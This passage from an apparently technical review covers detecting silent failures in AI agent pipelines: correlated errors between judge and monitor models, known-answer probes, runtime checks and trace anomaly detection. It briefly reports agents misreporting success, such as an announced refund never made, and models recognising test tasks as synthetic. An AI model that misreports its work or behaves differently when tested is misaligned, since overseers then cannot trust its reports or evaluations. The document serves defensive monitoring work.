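Here *k* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation between their errors. With *k* = 9 and *r* = 0.391, the result is about 2.2. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise it above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of the items, and its best member on 71.8%. On two other collections, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Agreement was still some evidence of a correct answer, since the models were right 90.9% of the time when all nine agreed. Some of the shared errors may have been reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, because Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed.

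For a monitor, the most relevant question is how often two models accept the same false claim. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show that this depends on each model's error rate and on the correlation between their errors:

shared false acceptance = *ab* + *r*√(*a*(1 − *a*)*b*(1 − *b*))

Here *a* and *b* are the fractions of false claims that each model accepts. If both models accept 20% of false claims and the correlation is 0.36, then 9.8% of false claims are accepted by both. Replacing one with a model from another family might lower the correlation to 0.26 and the share accepted by both to 8.2%. But if the new model accepts 25% of false claims, that share is 9.5%, and most of the benefit is gone.

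Gorbett and colleagues found much the same in 15 models from five families. They used probes, simple classifiers that estimate from a model's internal activity whether it treats a claim as true. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared false acceptance fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, shared false acceptance rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. An operator choosing a second model should therefore consider how accurate it is at least as carefully as who made it.

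Chen's results are somewhat more favourable to mixtures of models. When the models were of similar quality, a mixture whose members failed on different questions did better than repeated answers from a single model. But mixtures rarely beat the best single model, because it was hard to tell in advance which model would be right on a given question.

Peer comparison is also harder when agents run different models. Perseus relies on every drive in a machine being the same model, and in each of MeshHeal's experiments all the healthy agents ran the same language model. In a mixed group, a healthy agent with a slightly weaker model would always have a shortfall and might be isolated. An operator could allow for this by comparing each agent's shortfall with that agent's usual shortfall.

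The review scores could also be biased. Goel and colleagues found that models used as judges gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after controlling for accuracy. In one case, a large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a more accurate Llama model to be right 67% of the time. In a mixed group, an agent might therefore get low scores partly because it differs from its reviewers.

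Some shared errors can be found without a healthy peer or the right answer. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of opposite claims, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. If two models both accept both claims, they must share an error. In the models' text answers, this test exposed between 30% and 78% of the false claims that both had accepted, after a correction for the models' tendency to say yes. In the remaining cases, at least one model accepted the false claim and rejected the true one, which can't be distinguished from a correct judgement without knowing the answer.

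## Can test tasks with known answers catch a failure in production?

An operator sends a probe task with a known answer through the live system like any other piece of work and checks the output. Because the known answer doesn't depend on how the agents perform, this check can reveal a problem that affects them all equally, which comparing agents with one another can't. The recovery probes in *MeshHeal* have no known answers, so they lack this advantage.

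A probe tests only the parts of the system that it uses. *Understanding, Detecting and Localizing Partial Failures in Large System Software* (Lou, Huang and Smith, 2020) uses a stuck ZooKeeper server as its main example. Clients could still read data from the server, but their attempts to write data timed out. Restarting the lead server fixed the problem only briefly. The stuck server could still reply "imok" to the standard health query because the reply didn't depend on the code that had stuck.

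### What 100 partial failures had in common

Lou and colleagues examined 100 failures in which part of a server program stopped working properly while the rest kept running. They chose 20 at random from the bug reports marked critical for each of five widely used programs. In 48 failures some function got stuck, and in 17 an operation became very slow. Another 15 were silent, meaning the program lost or corrupted data or returned a wrong result. In one of these, the Apache web server answered a request for a script with an image.

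Specific conditions, such as a damaged message or a fault in another process, triggered 71 of the failures. Those conditions would have been hard to reproduce in tests before release, which is the main argument for testing in production. The median diagnosis took more than six days. People have to notice a failure before they can report it, so the sample probably contains too few silent ones.

### Watchdogs that imitate the program

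Lou and colleagues then built OmegaGen, a tool that analyses a program's code and generates watchdogs for it. A watchdog runs alongside the main program and regularly repeats some of its real operations. If an operation fails for the watchdog, it is probably failing for the program too. OmegaGen works in five steps:

1. It finds the code that keeps running while the program is in service, and ignores tasks that happen once, such as starting up.
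2. Within that code, it looks for operations that conditions in production can break, such as writing to a disk, using the network or waiting for another thread.
3. It discards the rest. The ZooKeeper function that saves the server's data also counts entries and builds file paths, but OmegaGen keeps only the instruction that writes each record.
4. It turns what is left into a checker, and adds code to the main program that supplies the checker with the data the program is currently using.
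5. It adds a time limit, four seconds by default, and code that catches any error.

In the ZooKeeper incident, the watchdog got stuck on the same write as the server. It reported the failure after 4.3 seconds and identified the faulty instruction.

A watchdog that repeats real operations could easily do damage, so OmegaGen's watchdogs work on copies of the data and write to separate test files. When Lou and colleagues switched these protections off, some saved data became corrupted and systems crashed. A program could also hang because the watchdog had read data meant for the program.

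They tested the watchdogs on 22 real failures in six systems, alongside four other kinds of detector:

| Detector | Failures detected | False alarms, as a share of checks |
|---|---|---|
| OmegaGen's watchdogs | 20 of 22 | 0–1.2% |
| Scan of logs and health measurements | 11 of 22 | 0–9.6% |
| Monitor of memory, disk and threads | 9 of 22 | 0–6.3% |
| Reports from callers, based on Panorama | 7 of 22 | Not reported |
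| Probes with made-up requests | 3 of 22 | 0 |

The watchdogs' median detection time was 4.2 seconds. They reduced the systems' throughput by 5.0% to 6.6%, while the probes reduced it by at most 3.2%. The watchdogs' false alarms occurred mostly under heavy load, and almost all disappeared when the watchdogs confirmed an error before reporting it.

The comparison probably understates how well probes can work. Lou and colleagues wrote the rival detectors themselves, and their probes missed even the ZooKeeper incident, in which ordinary writes were timing out. The watchdogs also had an advantage, because seven of the 22 failures came from the study that had guided OmegaGen's design. They caught 20 failures, eight of them only through rules written for the particular system.

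OmegaGen deliberately skips steps such as sorting a list, because a sorting bug gives the same wrong result every time and tests before release should catch it. One of the two failures it missed involved such a step, which mainly built a data structure. Lou and colleagues acknowledge that their watchdogs are ineffective against silent semantic failures.

That limit matters much more for agents. An imitation watchdog could repeat a pipeline's searches and database queries and report a tool that had stopped responding. But a bad summary, like a mistake in the sorting step, raises no error. Passing a test before release doesn't guarantee correct output in production either, because an agent may do a task correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. To check the content of an agent's output in production, an operator needs to know the correct answer.

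### Chips that silently give wrong results

Engineers already use known answers to find computer chips that calculate wrongly without crashing. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (2021), a study from Facebook, describes running particular calculations on machines in the company's data centres and comparing the results with reference values. Some tests run on machines already out of service for maintenance. Others require taking working machines out of service on a schedule, for example every 15 days, which costs more.

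Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing*, estimate that about one chip in a thousand at Google has a manufacturing defect that can cause such errors. On one server platform, tests just before machines entered service found 12% of the defective machines that Google eventually identified, and later tests found 29%. Engineers found another 49% by following up suspicious events, and checks built into important software caught the remaining 10%. These figures include machines whose defects caused crashes. Each method searched only the machines that earlier methods had missed, so the percentages don't show which method works best.

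Testing with known answers is slow when faults are intermittent. Among processors already known to corrupt results, the median one gave a wrong output about once in 1,200 hours of testing. A faulty agent would probably fail far more often, but each agent test takes longer and costs more than a processor test.

### Probes for the security pipeline

The operator of the security pipeline now runs a synthetic alert as a simple probe. It would have caught the empty verdicts, but not a backup model that wrote "benign" for every alert.

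To catch that failure, the operator would also have to check the verdict, and the test alert would have to describe a real attack. A second test alert should describe something harmless, in case a model starts calling everything malicious. Both should enter the pipeline where real alerts do, and the operator should check the card that people receive. A test alert sent straight to the model would skip the program that discarded the empty verdicts.

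A probe can also fail because the probe itself is wrong. *ProbeAgent* (2026), a system for diagnosing agent failures, builds its tests from benchmark tasks. It uses a test only after checking that the instructions, the environment and the answer-checking program agree. A separate agent looks for shortcuts, missing requirements and leaked solutions. An operator can then break the pipeline on purpose to see whether the probe fails, much as Wu used sabotage to validate a monitor for fluent, false output.

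### How many probes does it take?

A few probes are enough to detect a complete failure. If a healthy pipeline gets 95% of probe tasks right, three probes in a row will all fail by chance about one time in 8,000. With one probe every ten minutes, the operator would know within about half an hour.

A partial decline takes far more. Suppose the success rate falls from *p*₀ to *p*₁. The usual approximation for the number of probes needed is:

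*n* = [(1.645√(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.842√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))) / (*p*₀ − *p*₁)]²

The 1.645 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when nothing has changed, and the 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting the decline. For a fall from 95% to 90%, the result is about 150 probes, or roughly a day's worth at one every ten minutes. Smaller declines quickly become expensive to detect:

| Success rate falls from 95% to | Probes needed |
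|---|---|
| 90% | About 150 |
| 92% | About 380 |
| 94% | About 3,100 |

These figures assume that the operator already knows the normal success rate. Without it, detecting the fall to 90% takes about 340 probes before the change and 340 after it. The 5% chance of a false alarm applies to every test, so a daily test would raise a false alarm about every 20 days. Reducing that chance to 1% raises the number of probes needed from 150 to about 230.

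The formula also assumes that each probe is an independent sample of the pipeline's work. Running ten tasks 15 times each gives 150 results, but those results reveal little about kinds of work the ten tasks don't cover.

A project called DailyBench ran benchmark questions against five commercial models every day but stopped after 40 days because of the expense, according to *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026).

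Much cheaper probes can show that a model has changed, but not whether its answers are wrong. Before a model writes a token, it calculates a probability for each token it might write. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent models the single letter "x" and recorded the highest of these probabilities for the first token of the reply. They estimated that doing this every hour would cost $0.14 a year for GPT-4.1, compared with $332 for a set of 100 algebra questions.

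Most commercial services don't reveal token probabilities. In their 2026 study, Chauvin and colleagues therefore looked for prompts on which two first tokens were almost equally likely, so that even a tiny change in the model would change which was more likely. They used these prompts to monitor 53 services for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. In one case, the provider's public log confirmed a switch to an entirely different model.

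A probe like this could have revealed the switch to the backup model if it had been sent through the wrapper program in the security pipeline. It could also raise an alarm over a harmless update or miss a fault in the software around the model.

### Rare faults

Random probes can miss faults that affect only a small share of requests. If a fault affects a fraction *q* of requests, *n* random probes all miss it with probability (1 − *q*)^*n*. For a fault that affects 0.8% of requests, 100 probes all miss it about 45% of the time. It takes about 370 probes to have a 95% chance of reaching it at least once. A single failed probe may also look like an ordinary mistake.

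Probes can work better when operators choose the route each one takes. *Live Forensics for Distributed Storage Systems* (Jha, Cui and colleagues, 2019) describes a monitor for a large storage system. One of the system's forwarding machines kept sending heartbeats while it dropped requests, and for several hours the applications that depended on it lost more than a quarter of their data rate. The monitor sends over 5,000 small requests a minute, routed to cover every storage server and disk group. These requests use less than 0.01% of the system's peak capacity.

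If one faulty server in 125 handles the 0.8% of requests, then 125 probes sent at random miss that server about 37% of the time, while sending one probe to each server always reaches it. In an agent pipeline, the equivalent is to probe each model, tool and type of hardware separately and compare the results by route. The operator has to know the routes and be able to choose among them, which is often impossible when another company runs the model.

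### What evaluations missed at two AI companies

AI companies run large sets of scored test tasks, called evaluations, so their incidents give some idea of how well probes work at scale. Chauvin and colleagues recount one such incident in the 2026 study. In 2025, bugs in Anthropic's infrastructure made Claude's answers worse. The bugs went undetected for weeks, even though they affected 16% of requests to the Claude Sonnet 4 model at their peak.

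Random probes can easily reach a fault that affects 16% of requests, since 20 of them would all miss it only about 3% of the time. Recognising the fault from the results can be much harder. If the success rate fell from 95% to 75% on the affected requests, it would fall only to 91.8% across all requests, and a monitor would need about 340 probes to detect the difference.

The three changes behind the complaints about Claude Code in early 2026 affected different groups of users at different times. The combined effect looked like a broad but inconsistent decline, and Anthropic says that neither its evaluations nor its staff's own use reproduced the problems at first. Each change exposed a different weakness in testing:

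- The bug that kept deleting the model's reasoning appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. A probe that starts a new session, does a task and stops would never meet that condition, so sending more of them would not have helped.
- The evaluations that Anthropic ran before adding the instruction to write less lacked the tasks that would have exposed its effect. Even with the right tasks, a 3% drop takes hundreds of runs to detect reliably.
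- Evaluations did show that less thinking made the model slightly worse, and Anthropic accepted this in return for faster answers until users objected. A test can measure a decline, but somebody still has to decide whether it matters.

Fortune (2026) reported that some users felt "gaslit" by the company's response to their complaints and said they had cancelled their subscriptions. A company that trusts its evaluations too much may dismiss people who have noticed a real fault.

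OpenAI had a similar experience with its coding agent, Codex, in autumn 2025. Users reported that it had got worse, but staff use and the main product measurements showed no immediate sign of a problem. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes the investigation. Engineers were already running evaluations continuously. When they ran them separately on each type of hardware, they found slightly worse performance on some older machines, which they removed.

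The team also found a bug that could make the agent switch languages mid-sentence. It affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions, so 100 random probes would have missed it at least 78% of the time. Tibo says an improved feedback command helped engineers trace particular conversations to the hardware that handled them. The team found no single large cause for the complaints, so some of the decline users reported remains unexplained.

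Both companies decided that more of their staff should use the same version of the product as customers. This addresses the problem that neither their test tasks nor their internal use was close enough to what customers were doing.

### Probes that differ from real work

A pipeline can pass a test task but fail on the real work around it because the test is easier, shorter or cleaner. Chip makers have this problem too. They could not reproduce a fault in 36% of the suspect chips that Google returned for analysis, partly because they often couldn't run Google's full workloads. Mitra and colleagues acknowledge that some of those chips may have had no defect.

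Copying old tasks from real work makes probes more realistic, but the expected answers can go out of date. A search agent may fail a probe written last month because it correctly reports a new fact. The operator therefore has to maintain the answers as well as the tasks.

For some requests, a program can test the real work without knowing the answer. Dip and colleagues do this for database counts by adding two queries to the agent's own. If an agent counts the papers on cancer that concern humans, the harness also counts those that don't, and all papers on cancer. The first two counts must add up to the third. If the database ignores the condition about humans in both queries, all three counts are the same and the sum is twice what it should be. This method finds faults in the actual request, but it only works for quantities that divide neatly into parts, so it can't check a paragraph of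 analysis.

### Tasks with no single right answer

Many tasks have several good answers, and the checking program may accept a bad one. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked software project maintainers to review AI-written code that had passed the automatic grader of SWE-bench, a collection of real programming problems. They would not have accepted many of the changes. The grader seemed to reject valid code only rarely, doing so for one of 27 problems in a small check.

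An operator can choose narrower tasks that have definite answers, such as finding one planted fact in a set of documents. Such a task would reveal a search agent that had stopped reading the documents, but it would be a poor test of whether the agent's summaries are balanced or complete.

### Side effects and recognisable tests

A probe that goes through the whole pipeline may have real consequences. To test whether an agent can book a flight, the agent has to book one, and someone then has to cancel it. The operator could substitute a simulated airline, but then the probe wouldn't show whether the real booking service works. OmegaGen's use of test files involves a similar trade-off, because a storage system may put the test file on a healthy disk while the original is on a failing one.

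If an agent has memory, a test task can also change how it handles later work, as the watchdog's alert in the chat history did in Wu's system. An operator would need to remove each test task from the agent's memory afterwards, along with anything the agent had written about it.

Models may also recognise a test and behave differently. In early runs for *Diagnosing Tool-Selection Reasoning in LLM Agents with Canary Tools* (2026), the stronger models identified placeholder tool results as synthetic. This makes side effects harder to prevent, because a label such as "test booking" lets other programs cancel the booking safely but also reveals the test to any agent that can read it. The operator can avoid this by keeping the list of test tasks outside the pipeline, where only the checking and cleanup programs can read it.

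## Can the meaning of a correct result be written as automatic checks?

A probe tests only the task it sends. To catch a wrong result in a customer's task, an operator needs a runtime check, which is a rule about correct behaviour that a program tests automatically while the system handles real tasks. Conventional software needs such checks too, because it can also return wrong results without raising an error.

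### Broken promises in conventional software

*Demystifying and Checking Silent Semantic Violations in Large Distributed Systems* (Lou, Jing and Huang, 2022) examines 109 failures in which a program violated its guarantees to users without crashing, timing out or reporting an error. The cases came from bug reports for nine widely used systems. Such failures made up 20% to 57% of the valid reports sampled for each system, and 39% on average.

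Of the broken promises, 87% were stated in the documentation or the user's own settings, and 68% dated from the system's first stable release. In 73% of the cases, developers already had a test that covered the promise. The tests missed the failures because each test ran with a particular input, timing and settings, and the failure occurred only under different ones.

One of these promises is that ZooKeeper will delete a program's temporary entry when the program's session ends. A program can create such an entry to show other programs that it is running. In one failure, a program crashed but its entry stayed, so other programs kept trying to connect to the crashed program.

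Four of the bugs that broke this promise had different causes: two operations that ran at the same time, steps in the wrong order, an error handler that left out a step, and a change to the server's clock. A check on the promise itself could catch all four, while searching the code for any one of these causes would have missed the others.

Such a check would have to keep running, though. In 40% of the 109 cases, the system met its guarantee at first and violated it later, so a single check at the start would have passed.

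### Rules from past failures

Lou, Jing and Huang built Oathkeeper, which derives rules from failures that developers have already fixed:

1. It takes an old failure and the test that developers wrote when they fixed it.
2. It runs the test on the fixed version of the program and on the faulty one, and records what happens in each.
3. In the record from the fixed version, it looks for relations that match one of 18 templates, such as "whenever A happens, B follows".
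4. It keeps the relations that the faulty version breaks.
5. It discards any relation that fails during the system's other tests.

In the fixed version of ZooKeeper, for instance, a session's temporary entry disappears when the session closes, but in the faulty version the entry stays. Oathkeeper keeps the relation between these two events as a rule because it holds in the record from the fixed version and fails in the record from the faulty one.

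Oathkeeper derived 1,644 rules for three systems from 26 old failures. The rules detected six of seven later failures, in 0.91 seconds on average, and reduced throughput by 1.27%. All seven had new causes but violated guarantees related to those violated in the old failures, so the test shows that the rules can catch new bugs but not that they cover new guarantees. Between 4% and 12% of the rules that came into use raised false alarms.

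### From a test to a check

Oathkeeper needs somebody to have noticed and fixed a failure first. T2C, which Lou, Parikesit and colleagues (2025) describe in *Deriving Semantic Checkers from Tests to Detect Silent Failures*, starts from a program's ordinary tests instead. One of ZooKeeper's tests covers the promise about temporary entries:

1. A program opens a session and creates a temporary entry named "/stest".
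2. The program disconnects.
3. A second program connects and confirms that "/stest" still exists, because the first session has not yet expired.
4. The test waits for twice the session's time limit.
5. The second program confirms that "/stest" has gone.

ZooKeeper had this test before one of the failures described above, and it passed. In production, a rare timing bug left some temporary entries behind, but none of them was "/stest".

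T2C turns each assertion, meaning a statement that must be true for the test to pass, into a separate check. The final assertion changes as follows:

| In the test | In the runtime check |
|---|---|
| The entry is "/stest" | The entry can have any name |
| The test opens and ends the session itself | The check waits for a real program's session to end |
| The test waits for a fixed time | The check runs when the server closes the session |
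| The test fails if "/stest" still exists | The operator gets an alert if the entry still exists |

T2C replaces the fixed wait because a session might still be open when the wait ends, which would cause a false alarm. To find a better trigger, T2C records the server's operations during the test. The record shows that the server closes the session just before the final assertion, so T2C uses that event to start the check. It then runs the new check alongside the system's other tests and discards it if it raises a false alarm.

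T2C produced 672 checks for four systems. To test them, the researchers reproduced 20 silent failures that users had reported, and compared T2C with three other methods that they adapted or built themselves:

| Method | Failures detected | False alarms, as a share of checks | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| T2C | 15 of 20 | 0.6–3.2% | 1.4–9.1% |
| Oathkeeper's rules about events | 5 of 20 | 3.9–17.9% | 0.7–2.7% |
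| Rules about the values of variables | 3 of 20 | 4.7–22.8% | 24.8–93.3% |
| Original tests, run repeatedly on the live system | 1 of 20 | 2.6–68.9% | 0.1–4.4% |

The last method resembles sending probes with known answers. It did badly because its inputs never changed, which is also why the tests had missed the failures. T2C used the same kind of test but applied it to whatever real users were doing.

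Oathkeeper detected three of the five failures that T2C missed, so the two methods together would have caught 18 of the 20. T2C missed failures when no test covered the promised behaviour, or when a test lacked a useful assertion or was too tangled to generalise. When the researchers wrote the missing test for one of these failures, T2C derived a check from it and caught the failure. T2C also exposed an unknown bug in the latest ZooKeeper release, in which temporary entries on some servers never expired.

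### Checks written by a language model

T2C can't always determine what a number in a test stands for. Suppose a test adds the number 1 to an empty list and asserts that the list's length is 1. T2C might infer that the length should equal the value added, and raise a false alarm when someone adds a 5.

*FlyCatcher* (Souza, Lou and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write the check, since the model can use names and comments to work out what the test is about. The check keeps its own simplified record of the system's state. For a list, it could add one to a count whenever the program adds an item, subtract one whenever the program deletes an item, and compare the count with the length the program reports. *FlyCatcher* withholds the program's code while the model writes the check, so that the model can't copy the code, including any mistakes in it.

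FlyCatcher used 400 tests to produce 300 checks that raised no alarm when the systems' full test suites ran. T2C produced 88 from the same tests. FlyCatcher's language model, Claude Sonnet 4, rarely succeeded at the first attempt. Only 48 of its checks passed the first round of validation without feedback from compiling and running them, compared with 334 with feedback.

Souza and colleagues used mutation testing to measure what FlyCatcher's checks could catch. This means making many small changes to a program's code and counting how many the tests or checks detect. They made 3,366 changes to ZooKeeper. The tests missed 1,822, and FlyCatcher's checks caught 26 of those, or 1.4%.

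That percentage understates the checks' value, because some changes don't affect what a program does. Of 30 missed changes that the researchers inspected, 18 were of this kind, and the tests never triggered the other 12. If the same proportions held for all the missed changes, the checks would have caught about 3.5% of the real faults. Even so, this is a small share, which suggests that even a well-tested program's checks describe only a fraction of its correct behaviour. The paper also reports that T2C caught five faults and FlyCatcher caught 26, but the researchers ran T2C only on those 26, so the comparison can't show whether T2C would have caught faults that FlyCatcher missed.

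### Acceptance conditions for agents

An agent can misreport its own success, so a check on an agent should look at the database or files it was meant to change. For a task like the refund that Advani's airline agent announced but never made, an operator could write down acceptance conditions before the task starts and test them when the agent says it has finished:

| Condition | What it would catch |
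|---|---|
| The database has exactly one new refund for this booking | A refund that the agent announced but never made, or made twice |
| The amount follows from the fare and the airline's rules | A refund of the wrong amount |
| The booking qualifies for a refund | A refund that the agent should have refused |
| No other record has changed | Damage to another customer's booking |

Several recent systems contain parts of this design. *StructAgent* (2026) records the outcomes a task requires, each with its own check, and runs the checks again when the planning agent claims to be done. In *StateAct* (2026), an agent that operates a computer can't finish until a separate checker has inspected the saved result. The checker receives the original task and access to the machine, but not the agent's messages, plan or explanation, so these can't influence its verdict. The checker must find the file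 or database specified in the task, and it rejects evidence that exists only in a side file the agent created. If the result fails, the agent gets up to three rounds to correct it.

A booking may take a few seconds to appear in a database, so a check that immediately reports failure could cause the agent to book twice. The checks in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) can therefore return "unknown" as well as true or false. They only read data, so the system can safely repeat them until the answer is clear.

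### Rules about what an agent may do

Other systems check an action before the agent carries it out. A rule in *AgentSpec* (2025) consists of an event, a condition and a response. For example, when an agent is about to make a payment and the amount exceeds a limit, the system asks the user to confirm. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) adds rules about order, such as requiring an agent to authenticate a user before it calls certain tools. The system in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) can block an action that breaks a rule, redirect it to a safer alternative or refer it to a human.

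These rules can prevent forbidden actions but can't ensure that an agent does what it should. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) cites Schneider's 2000 proof that a monitor that can only stop a program can enforce exactly the rules of the form "this bad thing never happens". Such a monitor can stop an agent from paying a refund twice but can't make it pay one it has missed, so the operator still needs to check the final state.

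A permitted action can also have an effect that nobody approved. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) tests this with database triggers, small programs that run automatically when data changes. The agent submits the approved command unaltered, but a trigger changes the result. A rule that checks only the command would let it through, and the operator gets no warning because the tool runs without an error. The proposed system works out the result and compares it with what the user approved before saving it.

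The main comparison used 206 tasks, each in three variants, under four conditions and with three repetitions, totaling 7,416 runs. One condition was a simple rule that discarded the work whenever a tool reported an error. When the researchers planted no fault, this rule left the database correct in 597 of 618 runs, so even an error report isn't a perfect guide to whether work should be discarded. The number of runs exaggerates the evidence, because repeating a fixed sequence of calls adds little information about how agents behave. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) finds that tests of runtime rules for agents still cover a narrow range of operating conditions.

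### Code that passes every test

Programming should suit automatic checks better than most work that people give to agents, since so much code comes with tests. But the 170 vulnerable pieces of code that Bai and colleagues found had all passed the available tests. The cases fall into three groups:

| What the agent did | Cases |
|---|---|
| Left out a protection that the task needed | 82 |
| Added a weakness that was not in the original code | 52 |
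| Added a protection that an attacker could get around | 36 |

In one task, a program built an operating system command from a user's input and ran it, so an attacker could type text that made the computer run a different command. The agent limited the length of the input and renamed some variables, but left the dangerous call in place. The code passed the tests because they used only harmless inputs.

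A check that T2C or FlyCatcher derived from those tests would probably have passed it too. The tests specify what the program should return for normal inputs, but the security requirement is that no input may run an unwanted command, and nobody had written that as an assertion.

A general security rule could catch some of these cases. In 42 of them, the agent had kept a function known to be dangerous, which a program can find by searching the code. The 36 weak protections are harder to write a rule for. In one, the agent tried to keep users out of private folders by comparing file paths as plain text, which an attacker could get around. A rule that checked only whether a protection existed would have accepted it.

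Security rules also raise false alarms. The scanner and the scoring rule flagged 252 pieces of code that had passed the tests. The researchers read the flagged code and judged 82 of the flags, about a third, to be wrong.

The weaknesses often began before any agent wrote code. In one case, a planning agent divided a task into steps but left out any limit on which files a user could open. The next agent followed the plan, and a reviewer approved the code because it did everything the plan required. Acceptance conditions taken from the plan would have had the same gap, so an operator should derive them from the original request.

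### Why open-ended requests give few rules

Since 2008, ZooKeeper has been designed to delete temporary entries for every user and session, so a single rule covers a very large number of events, and developers have had years to correct it. By contrast, a request such as "summarise the recent research on this drug" may reach a pipeline only once, with no tests or record of past failures, and two very different summaries could both be good.

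*Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) handles this variety by defining a set of acceptable outcomes instead of one correct answer. The set can include a qualified refusal to answer or a handover to a human. This works well for a company's refund requests because they resemble one another. For a literature summary, someone would have to define what makes a summary acceptable, which is the judgement the check was supposed to replace.

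A language model can also write a new check for each task, as *Veritas* (2026) does for simulated customer-service tasks. The model receives a description of the task, the available tools and a copy of the database, and writes a program that compares the database before and after the agent's work. It has to infer which changes should occur, including whether the agent should have refused and changed nothing. If the model misreads the request in the same way as the agent, the check will pass the wrong result, which is a common-mode failure.

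Some rules apply to almost any summary. A program can check that each cited paper exists, that each quotation appears in its source and that the figures in a table add up. These checks take little compute and catch real errors, but they would still pass a summary that leaves out the one large trial in which the drug failed.

The security pipeline is somewhere in between. A rule could forbid the verdict "benign" for any alert about a file on a list of known malware. As soon as a listed file turned up, the rule would have exposed a backup model that called everything benign, but it would not catch the same wrong verdict on an attack that involved no listed file.

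### Does the check itself work?

When a check never raises an alarm, the system may be healthy or the check may not be working. The 67 checks in Wu's system that ran no code passed for months, until Wu exposed them by deliberately introducing a fault.

Wu calls this sabotage validation and now requires it for every new check. Someone introduces the fault that the check should catch, confirms that the check raises an alarm, and then removes the fault. The practice also exposed checks that searched the code for a phrase and found it in their own text, so they would have passed whatever the rest of the code contained.

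Not every method of validating automatically derived checks guards against checks that detect nothing. T2C discards a check that raises an alarm during a correct run, but an empty check never raises an alarm, so it would not be discarded. Oathkeeper offers some protection because it keeps a rule only if the faulty version of the program breaks it. FlyCatcher requires each check to contain at least one assertion, which excludes empty checks but not useless ones.

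Operators should also count how often each check runs. In a trial of Oathkeeper on ZooKeeper, only 11% of the rules were ever used. The events covered by the other 89% didn't occur, so the lack of reported violations was no evidence that ZooKeeper followed those rules.

An operator could test the refund check on a copy of the airline's database. After the agent makes a correct refund, the operator deletes the new record, changes the amount or alters another customer's booking, and runs the check after each change. The check should raise an alarm every time and pass once the operator restores the correct data. Deleting a required field would be a weaker test, because a format check would also catch that.

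Planted faults only show that a check catches the failures somebody thought of. Wu tested the assistant's checks with 16 destructive scenarios. Ten repeated known incidents, and six targeted suspected gaps. The checks caught all 16 only after Wu added new checks in response to the six that targeted gaps.

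## Does the record of a run give a silent failure away?

An anomaly detector doesn't require anyone to anticipate a failure. It compares a run's trace with those of other runs and raises an alarm if the trace looks unusual. It doesn't require the right answer either, so an operator can use it on open-ended tasks. But it can only work if runs with wrong answers look different from runs with right ones.

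### Turning a trace into numbers

A detector first reduces each trace to a list of measurements, called features. Pathak, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories*, a study from IBM, used 16 features in five groups:

| Group | What it covers | A problem it might reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | How much text the models read and wrote | An agent rereads the same documents |
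| Latency | Time per step and for the whole run | A tool hangs |
| Path | Which agents and tools ran, in what order, and how many different ones | An agent uses an irrelevant tool |
| Prompts and context | The instructions, their length, and intermediate inputs and outputs | An agent receives a truncated request |
| Model | The version of each model or tool | A backup model has taken over |

In the security pipeline, an empty verdict was much shorter than a normal one, so a detector that counted output tokens could have flagged the first empty verdict. A false "benign" with two sentences of reasoning would probably have had a normal length, latency and path, and only the name of the backup model would have stood out.

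A supervised detector learns from runs that people have labelled normal or anomalous. One common method, XGBoost, builds many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. A one-class detector learns from normal runs only. SVDD, for example, fits the smallest sphere that encloses most of the normal runs and flags any run outside it. One-class detectors suit silent failures better because an operator usually has many apparently normal runs and few known failures.

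### The IBM study

Pathak and colleagues tested both approaches on a stock-market assistant with three agents and a research-writing assistant with nine. They varied the users' questions, the agents' instructions and the underlying models to produce a wide range of runs.

| Method | Learns from | Accuracy, stock market | Accuracy, research writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | Normal and anomalous runs | 98.0% | 94.8% |
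| SVDD | Normal runs only | 96.5% | 89.6% |
| K-means clustering | Unlabelled runs | 85.3% | 83.0% |

These figures depend on what the researchers counted as an anomaly. A run was anomalous if any agent or tool ran more than once, if the trace contained an error, or if the agents left the path an expert had specified for that question. A run in which an agent searched twice and then answered correctly therefore counted as anomalous.

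The features include the total number of steps and the number of different steps. If the total is larger, a step was repeated, so a detector can partly relearn the labelling rule. Features of this kind had the most influence on the detectors' decisions. None of the three criteria covers whether the final answer was right. Pathak and colleagues list answers with missing details among the silent failures they want to detect, but their labels leave these out.

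Many of the anomalies weren't silent either. The trace contained an error in 43% of the anomalous stock-market runs and 50% of the anomalous research-writing runs, so an ordinary error monitor could have found those runs.

In the stock-market test set, XGBoost missed 13 of 438 anomalies, and SVDD missed the same 13 and three more. The missed runs are the best examples of silent failure in the study. They tended to be short and to drift off course without a repeated call or an error, so their features looked normal.

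The published counts don't show how common such misses were. Runs could have both a repeat and an error, so between 192 and 1,437 of the 2,921 stock-market anomalies had neither, which would be about 29 to 216 in the test set. If all 13 misses were of this type, XGBoost missed between 6% and 45% of the test-set anomalies with neither a repeat nor an error.

The paper also gives the number of stock-market runs as 4,275, but its 1,804 normal and 2,921 anomalous runs add up to 4,725. The larger number is probably correct, because the reported accuracies fit a test set of 709 runs, which is 15% of 4,725.

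### Repetition in successful runs

Agents often have good reasons to repeat themselves. *What Resolve Rate Hides* (Shu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) examines 2,500 runs in which coding agents tried to fix real software problems. It defines a search loop as at least ten searches or file reads in a row without an edit or a test. Search loops appeared in 56% of failed runs and 41% of successful ones. Since most runs succeeded, about two thirds of the runs with a search loop were successful.

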